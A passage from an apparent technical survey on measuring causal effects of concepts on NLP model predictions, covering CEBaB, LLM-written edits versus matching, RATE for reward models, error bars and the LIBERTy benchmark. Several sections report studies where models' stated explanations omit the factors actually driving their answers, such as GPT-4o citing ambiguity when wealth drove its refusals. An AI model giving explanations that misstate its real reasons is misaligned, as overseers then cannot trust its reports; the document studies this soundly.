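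The S-Learner hardly improved when the researchers added the human edits to its training data. They conclude that the proxies' gains come from training on the response to edits, not from more data. Their ablation supports this, since removing the objective $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$ raises the hidden-state proxy's L2 error for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79. The S-Learner is a weak control, though, because it reduces every review to four labels and couldn't have learned much from better text.

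The main drawback is that each explained model needs its own proxy. The researchers suggest deploying the proxy instead of the original. The hidden-state proxy for RoBERTa predicted star ratings about as accurately as RoBERTa itself. Its explanations had an L2 error of 0.47 for RoBERTa's behaviour and 0.37 for its own. Deploying the proxy helps a developer who can replace the model, but not an outside auditor who has to explain the one in use.

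*Causal Proxy Models* also tested a much simpler method, in which GPT-3 rewrote the review after seeing six human edits. Its L2 error was close to the hidden-state proxy's for RoBERTa (0.48 against 0.47) and lower for the LSTM (0.49 against 0.54).

### Writing the edit or finding a match

Gat and colleagues developed this idea in 2023. They wanted methods that don't depend on the model being explained, so that one set of edits or matches could explain any number of models. They tried two approaches.

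In the first method, a language model writes the edited review, following a prompt to change one named concept and keep the others fixed. The models used were ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, 2023), with and without three example edits in the prompt, and T5, a much smaller model trained on the human edits in CEBaB's inclusive training set.

The second approach improves on the matching baseline by learning which reviews make good matches. A network turns each review into a vector, and the best match is the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the original's. For the review with the rude waiter, training uses four kinds of text, from most to least similar:

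1. Correct edits, in which ChatGPT has made the waiter friendly and changed nothing else.
2. Valid matches, such as another diner's praise for the atmosphere, pizza and service.
3. Wrong edits, which change some other concept, for instance by deleting the decor.
4. Invalid matches, whose other concepts differ from the original's.

For each pair of kinds, a contrastive loss pulls the more suitable text towards the original and pushes the less suitable one away:

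$$\mathcal{L}(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{X_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{X_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{X_-} e^{s(x, x_-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity, $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the more and less suitable texts, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The four kinds of text form six pairs, so the full objective has six such terms. ChatGPT is needed only for training, after which the network searches ordinary reviews.

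Gat and colleagues explained five models: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2. The scores below are averages of the three distances over the five models and 24 concept changes. With ten candidates, each method averages the predicted effects from ten edits or ten matches.

| Method | One candidate | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by fine-tuned T5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
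| Edits by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching baseline from 2022 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching on a general-purpose RoBERTa embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching on an embedding trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the wanted value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Edits recovered the measured effects best, by a wide margin. T5 had the same advantage as the proxies, since it was also trained on this benchmark's human edits, but ChatGPT did nearly as well with only a dozen human edits in its prompts, three for each concept. For BERT, ChatGPT's edits had an L2 error of 0.45, the same as the best proxies, and they could also explain the other four models.

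Matching was far cheaper. Explaining 100 reviews took 0.27 seconds with learned matching, 84 seconds with T5 and about 250 seconds with ChatGPT.

The small pool of candidates limits matching. Gat and colleagues drew matches from roughly 730 reviews, half of the exclusive training set. Four concepts with three values each form 81 combinations of labels, which leaves about nine reviews for each on average and none for some. When the researchers added the human-edited test reviews to the pool, the error of learned matching fell to 0.09, because the network could then pick out nearly perfect matches, which were seldom available among ordinary reviews.

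The elaborate training made little difference with ordinary candidates. Removing any one kind of text from the objective left the average L2 error between 0.65 and 0.67, and training without any edits by ChatGPT gave 0.66. The full objective helped when the pool also contained wrong edits, which the simplified versions tended to select.

Matching with the embedding trained to predict stars did no better than choosing a review at random, probably because the embedding places reviews with the same rating close together. The nearest match then has nearly the same rating as the original, and the predicted effect is close to zero. But in 2026, Toker and colleagues found that matching on a fine-tuned model's representations did best overall on LIBERTy.

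Gat and colleagues left out the S-Learner because they believed the 2022 baseline had beaten it. Judging by its 2022 scores for BERT, the S-Learner would have averaged about 0.64, much worse than learned matching's 0.55 for the same model (lower is better).

A repeat of the experiment used tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, with the writer's age, gender and job as the concepts. Matches had to come from tweets about a different subject. Averaged over the one-candidate and ten-candidate results, the error was 0.39 for ChatGPT's edits, 0.59 for learned matching and 0.62 for the baseline. The published table gives the baseline's average as 0.66, but its individual scores average 0.62. GPT-4 wrote the reference edits, which may have favoured ChatGPT over the matching methods.

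### Why averaging over candidates helps

Using ten random reviews that share only the value of the changed concept gave a lower error (0.54) than using one review matched on all four labels (0.58). Much of the error from a single match must therefore be noise.

Suppose a method draws $K$ independent candidates for the same review. Let $\bar{p}$ be the effect it would predict with unlimited candidates, $t$ the measured effect, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single prediction. The expected squared L2 error is

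$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i - t \right\|^2 = \|\bar{p} - t\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Averaging reduces the second term, which comes from random sampling, but not the first, which comes from systematic differences between the candidates and the actual edit.

The matching baseline's L2 error on explanations of BERT fell from 0.81 with one candidate to 0.68 with ten. If we treat these averages as root mean squares, the error with unlimited candidates would be roughly 0.66, so ten candidates would give most of the possible improvement.

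With learned matching, lower-ranked matches resemble the original less, so adding them reduces the noise but increases the systematic error. For DistilBERT, the L2 error was lowest at about 20 matches, and after 100 it had risen back to the level of a single match.

Averaging can also make predicted effects too small. If one match moves all the probability from two stars to four and another moves it from two to five, each effect has a length of 1.41, but their average has a length of 1.22. Gat and colleagues report that averaging improved every method. This is true of the combined score, but for BERT the norm difference of learned matching rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41.

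### Getting the order right

An explanation may be useful even if its numbers are too small, as long as it ranks the concepts correctly. A company that audits a hiring model may mainly want to know whether gender matters more than experience. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method $S$ order-faithful if, for any two changes of concept $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \text{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

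They consider this necessary for a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately describes how the model reaches its predictions. The effects keep their signs, so a change that sharply lowers the rating ranks below one that slightly raises it. Ranking concepts by importance requires comparing absolute values instead.

Toker and colleagues turned the condition into a score for individual inputs. For two changes to the same text, they subtract one measured effect from the other, do the same for the predicted effects, and calculate the share of classes in which the two differences have the same sign.

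Suppose the measured effects are (−0.4, 0, +0.4) for food and (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) for service, and a method predicts half of each. The measured difference between food and service is (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2), and the predicted one is (−0.15, +0.05, +0.1). All three signs agree, so the method gets a perfect score of 1 despite its L2 error of 0.28 for food. The score therefore suits methods whose outputs are on an arbitrary scale.

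### What the theorem proves

Gat and colleagues prove a theorem with two halves. The first half states that explanation methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. They define an approximate counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ as a text that satisfies

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x_{c'}) + \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\epsilon] = 0$$

where $x_{c'}$ is the true counterfactual, the review that the same diner would have written if the concept had been different. The proof is short. The errors average to zero, so the expected prediction on the approximate texts equals the expected prediction under the intervention. The method's expected score is then exactly CaCE, and it ranks any two changes correctly.

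The second half concerns non-causal methods, which Gat and colleagues define as methods that use only the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept under study. ConExp is one example. For every data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, a model and a pair of changes for which such a method ranks the two effects in the wrong order.

To prove this, suppose the effect of changing $C_1$ from $c_1$ to $c_1'$ exceeds the effect of some change to $C_2$ by $d$. Add a hidden concept $C_0$ that equals 0 exactly when $C_1 = c_1$ in the observed data, and replace the model with

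$$f' = f + 2d \cdot \mathbf{1}[C_1 = c_1] - 2d \cdot \mathbf{1}[C_0 = 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the observed data, the two added terms always cancel, so a non-causal method sees the same data and gives the same answer as before. An intervention on $C_1$ leaves $C_0$ alone, so the terms no longer cancel. The effect of $C_1$ falls by $2d$, which puts it below the effect of $C_2$. (The published proof has the signs of the added terms reversed, which would increase the effect of $C_1$ instead. Swapping them repairs the argument.)

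The model in this proof reads the hidden concept directly. A classifier that receives only the text cannot do that, but it can run into the same problem. Suppose every review with a rude waiter also complains of cold food, and the model subtracts 0.1 for a rude waiter, 0.5 for cold food and 0.3 for noise. If a short-staffed kitchen causes both the rudeness and the cold food, a friendly waiter would still bring a cold meal, so service has an effect of 0.1, less than noise. If instead rude waiters let the food go cold, a friendly waiter would bring it hot, so service has an effect of 0.6, more than noise. The reviews, outputs and labels could be identical in both cases, so a non-causal method would give the same ranking for both, and that ranking would be wrong in one of them.

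This shows only that the observed data can't rule out ConExp misranking a model's concepts, not that it does so for any particular model. Matching has the same problem because it also relies on observed texts, labels and outputs. If a hidden cause links the concept to something else that affects the prediction, the matches' errors no longer average to zero, so the first half of the theorem no longer applies to them.

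The guarantee therefore depends on edits meeting the definition of an approximate counterfactual, and whether real edits do so is an empirical question. A language model asked to make the decor sound lovely may make the whole review warmer, which would raise the rating every time. In BERT, changing service from negative to positive raises the predicted rating by 1.42 stars, and the same change to ambiance raises it by 1.27. If edits to ambiance overstated its effect by 0.2 stars while edits to service were accurate, ambiance would appear to have the larger effect, and averaging over more edits would make this wrong order look more certain.

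## What if the edit changes too much, or the samples are few?

An edit can change more than the intended concept. For example, editing a review to praise the decor may also make its tone warmer. These off-target changes bias the estimate, and using more edits doesn't remove the bias. Using too few edits, or too few answers from a model whose answers vary randomly, causes random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

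### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

When GPT-4o rewrites text, it also tidies it. Reber and colleagues asked it to shorten film reviews, and it removed leftover formatting code as well. When they asked it to change only whether a review began with a vowel, it also corrected the spelling. Reward models tend to score tidy text higher, so part of the change in score comes from the tidying.

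Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time, back to the original value of the concept. It then compares the two rewrites, both of them tidy, and uses the original only as a starting point. Let $R(y)$ be the reward model's score for text $y$, and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of $y$ with the concept set to $w$. The estimates for a single text are:

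| Original | One rewrite | Two rewrites (RATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | $R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ |
| Lacks the concept | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$ |

Averaging the first row over texts gives the effect on the treated, and averaging the second gives the effect on the untreated.

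Suppose positive sentiment adds 0.5 to a review's score, tidying adds 0.4, and an untidy negative review scores 1.0. An untidy positive review then scores 1.5.

| Original | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.5 | 1.4 (negative, tidy) | 1.9 (positive, tidy) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 1.0 | 1.9 (positive, tidy) | 1.4 (negative, tidy) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

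A single rewrite has the same weakness as Goyal and colleagues' encoder-decoder method, which compared original images with generated ones. The errors cancel in the average of 0.1 and 0.9, but if 80% of the reviews were positive, the average would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. In general, if a share $p$ of the originals have the concept, the error in the average from one rewrite is

$$(1-p)\,t_0 - p\,t_1$$

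where $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the average effects of tidying on originals with and without the concept. Barring a lucky coincidence, this is zero only if the two groups are equally large and tidying helps both equally. If the positive reviews were already tidy, so that $t_1 = 0$, equal groups would give 0.7.

### When two rewrites aren't enough

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The off-target changes must come from the same distribution whether the rewrite adds or removes the concept, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the concept is present.

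One printed example in the RATE paper seems to break the assumption about direction. The original response listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares students to do. To make it negative, GPT-4o listed what the degree does *not* prepare them to do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the original meaning, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE counts the whole difference of 0.070 as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version also no longer answered the question. This off-target change happens only in the rewrite to negative, so it can't cancel out.

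The second assumption fails if typos matter more in some reviews than in others. Suppose, in the example, that tidying adds 0.4 to positive reviews but only 0.1 to negative ones. The effect of sentiment on the untidy originals is still 0.5, but RATE compares a tidy positive review (1.9) with a tidy negative one (1.1) and gives 0.8. That is the correct effect for tidy text, which may not be the text the auditor cares about.

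The assumption about off-target changes also implies that the second rewrite is no tidier than the first. If GPT-4o corrected only half of the remaining typos each time, the first rewrite would add 0.2 and the second another 0.1. RATE would then give 0.6 for positive originals and 0.4 for negative ones, which is still closer to the true effect than the 0.3 and 0.7 from a single rewrite.

Some large off-target changes do cancel. In another example, the original response apologised for not understanding what "task rabbit" meant. Asked to make it more positive, GPT-4o explained what Task Rabbit does, which raised the score from 0.077 to 0.108. The rewrite back to negative kept the explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a sentiment effect of 0.031, which includes the value of answering the question at all. RATE compares the two rewrites, which both contain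 the explanation, and gives an effect of 0.014.

### Tests with a known effect

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should score reviews lower for typos but not for their first letter, so the effect of starting with a vowel should be about zero. In one example, with typos in 30% of the words, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite therefore gives the vowel an effect of −2.0, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference between groups both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

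They ran a similar test on a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, using roughly 9,000 film reviews. The length of a review should hardly affect this classifier. Across samples, they raised the share of long reviews from half to all among positive reviews and lowered it from half to none among negative ones. The plain difference between long and short reviews changed sharply, but RATE's estimate did not. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards. A third test used 5,148 responses with human ratings for helpfulness, and the effect it measured should be positive rather than zero. RATE was again the most stable as the researchers strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity.

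These tests show that RATE can remove typo-like errors and the influence of a skewed sample. They don't cover the harder case where an off-target change depends on the direction of the rewrite.

### Do reward models prefer long answers?

For real reward models from 2024, the plain difference between groups gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent preference for long answers may come from how people measured it. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a bias towards length. RATE's estimates show a smaller reduction in length bias than the plain comparison does, and suggest that the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

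The eight randomly chosen answers that they print from ELI5, a collection of answers to everyday questions, show how much the second rewrite can matter. A reward model called ArmoRM gave these texts scores between 0.08 and 0.17. The average effects of length, calculated from the printed scores, are:

| Originals | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.009 | 0.000 |
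| All eight | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Longer answers seem clearly better with one rewrite, but the effect almost disappears with two. The short originals were often informal, and GPT-4o polished them as it lengthened them.

One of the long answers, about the website Digg, scored 0.137 at first, 0.113 after GPT-4o shortened it and 0.110 after GPT-4o lengthened it again. The first rewrite probably removed details that the second couldn't restore. RATE doesn't count the drop in score as an effect of length, which is right only if "longer" means "more words" and doesn't include "more detailed".

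### How uncertain is an average of eight?

Let $d_i$ be the estimated effect for text $i$, $\bar{d}$ the average over $n$ texts, and SE the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in $\bar{d}$. For paired differences,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two language models on the same questions. For the eight ELI5 answers, the standard error of the RATE estimate is 0.0026, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.008. Length could therefore have a small effect in either direction.

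Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. Treating the eight long rewrites and the eight short ones as unrelated groups would give a standard error of 0.014, over five times as large. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 29 times as many texts.

The single-rewrite estimate from the same eight answers has an interval of 0.006 to 0.031, which excludes zero and most of the RATE interval. An auditor who stopped after one rewrite would report a statistically significant preference for length that may come from the tidying.

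### Ten edits of one review aren't ten reviews

The formula assumes that the differences are independent, which fails when several of them come from the same original. Edits that make a rude waiter friendly will probably all have a large effect if the review is mostly about the waiter, and a small one if it mentions him in passing. So a tenth edit of the same review adds less information than an edit of a new one. CEBaB has this structure, with more than six versions of each review on average.

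A clustered standard error allows for this. In the form given by *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), it adds the products of deviations within each cluster, here the set of edits that share an original:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{c} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})(d_{j,c} - \bar{d})}$$

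If edits of the same review tend to have similar effects, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With $m$ edits per original and a correlation of $\rho$ between their effects, the variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as large as for independent edits. For 100 reviews with ten edits each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 1,000 edits give about as much precision as 180 independent ones, and the simple formula gives a standard error less than half the correct size.

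An auditor can also resample whole originals many times, keeping each with all its edits, and recalculate the average each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Measuring effects when the answers vary

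Classifiers like BERT return the same probabilities every time they are given the same text. A chatbot asked to reason and then choose an answer may choose differently on each run, and its developer may not reveal the probabilities. The auditor then has to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, which adds another source of random error. With 50 answers to each version of a question, and a true probability near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 10 percentage points.

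Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Walk the Talk?*, which tests whether language models' explanations give the real reasons for their answers. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 answers, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

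They define the effect of a concept $C$ on a question $x$ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x_{c'}) \ln \frac{P(y \mid x_{c'})}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x_{c'}$ is the question with the concept changed to $c'$, $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. In the nursing example, the probabilities for candidates A and B go from (0.26, 0.74) to (0.70, 0.30), so the effect of gender is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42.

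Like the mean absolute change, this measure is never negative, so noise can't cancel out. If two sets of 50 answers were drawn from the same probabilities over three possible answers, the calculated divergence would average about 0.04.

### Borrowing strength from related concepts

Matton and colleagues reduce this noise with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together. For each edit, a regression describes how the edit changes the odds of answer $y$ relative to a reference answer $y_b$:

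$$\ln \frac{P(y)}{P(y_b)} = \alpha_y + \beta_y I, \qquad \beta_y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_K)$$

where $I$ is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. The coefficient $\beta_y$ is the effect of the edit, and $\sigma_K$ describes how large effects usually are for concepts in category $K$, such as "identity" or "context". The model learns $\sigma_K$ from every question that has a concept in that category. The average is fixed at zero because related concepts may have equally strong effects in different directions. Gender might favour candidate A in one question and candidate B in the next.

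The model therefore shrinks a large estimate less if similar concepts have also had large effects. It roughly multiplies the raw estimate by $\sigma_K^2 / (\sigma_K^2 + s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard error. If 25 of 50 answers favour candidate A before an edit and 31 of 50 after it, the raw coefficient is about 0.5 and $s$ is about 0.4. For a context concept with $\sigma_K = 0.2$, the model shrinks the coefficient to 0.1, a change from 50% to about 52%. For an identity concept with $\sigma_K = 1$, it shrinks the coefficient only to 0.43, a change from 50% to about 61%.

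If the time of day affects one answer, but context concepts rarely matter elsewhere, pooling will make the estimate of that effect too small. The results also depend on the choice of categories, which Matton and colleagues made partly by hand. GPT-4o sorted the concepts in the social-bias questions into 40 categories, but most were too small for pooling to help, so the researchers merged them into three.

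### Did the stated reasons match the effects?

The study tested GPT-3.5 and the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and each model answered every version of a question 50 times, giving 14,900 answers per model on the social-bias questions and 17,200 on the medical ones.

GPT-4o also read the explanations and recorded how often they implied that each concept had influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues then calculated the correlation between these rates and the measured effects within each question, using a second hierarchical model to pool the questions. A correlation of 1 means that a model's explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects. The ranges are 90% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals:

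| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues highlight that the oldest model scored highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that explanations only partly match effects, because all three models scored 0.95 in the same analysis on five questions with clear answers, such as who stayed in the car.

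In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and GPT-4o is asked which of them is incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They all cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between the men, but when the edit removed their wealth, it often chose the one who had asked for help. It explained its refusals by citing the question's ambiguity, even though the question was just as ambiguous after the edit. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity.

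A medical question described a young woman with anorexia who was alert when she arrived at hospital. Her alertness had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, 0.32, but none of the model's explanations mentioned her alertness. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Some of the mismatches may come from the edits. Deleting the word "anorexic" had almost no effect on any of the models, although their explanations always cited it. The patient in the edited question still called herself fat and refused to eat, so a model could infer the diagnosis. The researchers removed concepts from the medical questions but never replaced them, which makes this problem more likely. They also compared each edited question with the original, without a second rewrite, so the effects they measured include those of any unintended changes GPT-4o made.

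### Newer models and smaller effects

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students, and the study looked for influences on those decisions that the models didn't mention. A language model proposed concepts that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the concept and one with less. Because both versions are edits, any tidying the language model does should largely cancel out, as it does in RATE.

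The unmentioned effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. All those involving gender, race or ethnicity favoured women and minority applicants. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed. A concept counted as unmentioned if it was cited in fewer than 30% of such answers.

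For decisions that are simply yes or no, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision and checks whether the rest lean one way. If $b$ pairs change in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

The religion test used 2,500 applications and found a net effect of 3.7 percentage points, with a p-value of about one in a million. Given those figures, roughly 14% of the decisions must have changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Most of these changes cancelled out, and many were probably random, since the model answered each version only once. Counting all the changed decisions would have made religion look far more influential than the net effect does.

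The 2026 benchmark *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do) tests a model's stated reasons by inserting flawed reasoning into its train of thought and checking whether the rest of the answer responds coherently. Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases. The benchmark measures whether the written reasoning drives the answer, not which concepts in the question do.

### Checking the edits

After an edit, someone should relabel every concept in both versions, not just the one that was meant to change. Matton and colleagues read 50 edited questions from each task and found errors in 6% of the social-bias edits and 10% of the medical ones. Some edits missed a mention of the concept, and others changed a second concept. With samples of 50, the true error rates could be as high as 16% and 21%. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated check for such problems rejected 42% of the proposed concepts.

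Relabelling would still miss a change in an unlabelled concept, such as price in CEBaB. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for correcting biased AI judges, allows for such misses by assuming that some faulty rewrites pass every check. Its error bound grows as the faults get larger relative to the weakest real signal.

Null edits, which change the input but not the concept, catch more of these problems. The sham inpainting that Nauta and colleagues used on skin images is one example. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They also revisited a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger change than paraphrasing did.

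A null edit should change about as much text as the real one. Yang and colleagues closely match the share of words changed, then test whether the real edit changes the model's probabilities more than a paraphrase of the same question does. If the effect has a direction, an auditor can subtract the average effect of the null edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) does this by masking either the correct answer or an unrelated phrase of equal size in the same passage, then subtracting the second drop in accuracy from the first.

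A concept may still have an effect even if its edit doesn't beat the null edit. If we treat the two rates for DeepSeek-R1 as independent, the difference of 0.8 points has a 95% interval from about −2 to 4 points. Gender could also push answers consistently in one direction while paraphrases push them at random, and we can't distinguish these by counting changed answers. Yang and colleagues used a measure that includes direction, and did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

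Reporting the interval shows when a study was too small. If 14% of decisions change and the net effect is 3.7 points, as in the religion test, an auditor needs about 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 120 concepts requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, which raises the number to about 2,000 pairs per concept.

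## Is a human edit the right reference for a causal effect?

CEBaB's reference effects come from human edits, which are only guesses at what the diner would have written. In January 2026, Toker and colleagues released LIBERTy, a benchmark whose texts come from a data-generating process they wrote, so they can work out what each text would have been if one concept had been different.

The new reference reversed one of the main findings from CEBaB. On CEBaB, edits by a language model had recovered effects far better than matching, but on LIBERTy they did worse than all five kinds of matching tested.

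### One CV, written twice

LIBERTy has three datasets, each with its own structural causal model. In the one for CV screening, a candidate's race, gender and age affect education, which in turn affects socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates. Every concept value has a number. For work experience, 0 means 2–5 years, 1 means 6–10 years and 2 means 11–25 years, and the equation is

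$$\text{experience} = \text{round}\left(0.5 \times \text{age group} + 0.3 \times \text{education} + \text{noise}\right)$$

with results outside the range moved to the nearest end. The noise is a random number that covers everything else about the candidate's career.

A pair of CVs comes about in five steps:

1. Draw the concept values from the equations and record the noise.
2. Draw a persona and a template. The persona is three short facts, such as why the candidate chose the job. The template is an outline taken from a real personal statement. Gemini 1.5 Pro prepared both.
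3. Have GPT-4o write a personal statement from the concept values, the persona and the template, at temperature zero (without random sampling).
4. Set one concept to a new value, keep all the recorded noise, and recompute the concepts that depend on it.
5. Have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same persona and template.

Take a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44 with a bachelor's degree, and change the degree to a master's. The equations below are LIBERTy's, but the noise values are invented:

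| Concept | Noise | Original sum and value | Sum and value with a master's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.2 | 1.0, bachelor's | set to master's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.1 | 0.8, medium | 1.25, medium |
| Work experience | −0.4 | 0.4, 2–5 years | 0.7, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | −0.3 | 0.2, no | 0.4, no |
| Certificates | 0 | 0.15, no | 0.45, no |
| Quality (the label) | −0.2 | 0.1, not recommended | 0.7, potential hire |

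The label changes only because the experience changes too. With a master's degree and the original experience, the sum for quality would be 0.4, and the candidate would still not be recommended. LIBERTy therefore measures the total effect of education.

The second CV is a structural counterfactual, meaning the text that the same process produces from the same outside causes after an intervention. GPT-4o counts as part of that process, but it receives only the concept values, not the causal graph.

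### Why random sampling would break the pair

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally draws one at random. Those draws are outside causes as well, and LIBERTy has no way to record them or hold them fixed. Toker and colleagues report that with random sampling, changing one concept in the prompt often produces an entirely new story. Suppose a hiring model scores two such stories 0.55 and 0.70, although both have the same concept values. If a concept had also changed between them, this difference of 0.15 would look like part of that concept's effect.

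At temperature zero, GPT-4o always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt gives the same text if the service is fully repeatable. This also makes the writing repetitive. The personas and templates are meant to restore some variety, and for CVs they allow more than a million combinations for each set of concept values.

Bynum and Cho (2024) handle the randomness differently in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*. A user draws the causal graph, and a language model fills in each variable by completing a sentence. To make a counterfactual, they keep the recorded outside causes and every variable that doesn't depend on the changed one, then sample the rest again. Two runs can therefore give different counterfactuals for the same case.

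*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) instead reuses the randomness. It writes the random choice of a word as

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(w) + g_w\right]$$

where $p(w)$ is the word's probability and $g_w$ is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. This picks each word with exactly its own probability. The method infers values of $g_w$ that could have produced the original text and uses them again for the second one.

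### Three kinds of text

| Dataset | Text | Label | Test pairs | Average words | Concept values present | Plausibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with HR | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 | 97.9% | 4.63 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 | 100% | 4.62 |
| CV screening | A personal statement | Candidate quality, three levels | 998 | 313 | 84.7% | 4.07 |

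Each dataset also has 1,500 texts for the explained model and 500 for the explanation methods, none with counterfactuals. The texts are much longer than the reviews in CEBaB, few of which exceed 60 words.

The last two columns come from 13 graduates, who checked 349 texts and 312 pairs. They marked which concept values each text stated or implied, and rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts of a pair in parallel worlds. CVs scored worst on both measures. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive concepts. This would affect the measurements, because no model can respond directly to a candidate's race if GPT-4o leaves it out of both versions.

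### Edits fall behind matching

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 on LIBERTy's texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The error is the mean of the three distances used on CEBaB:

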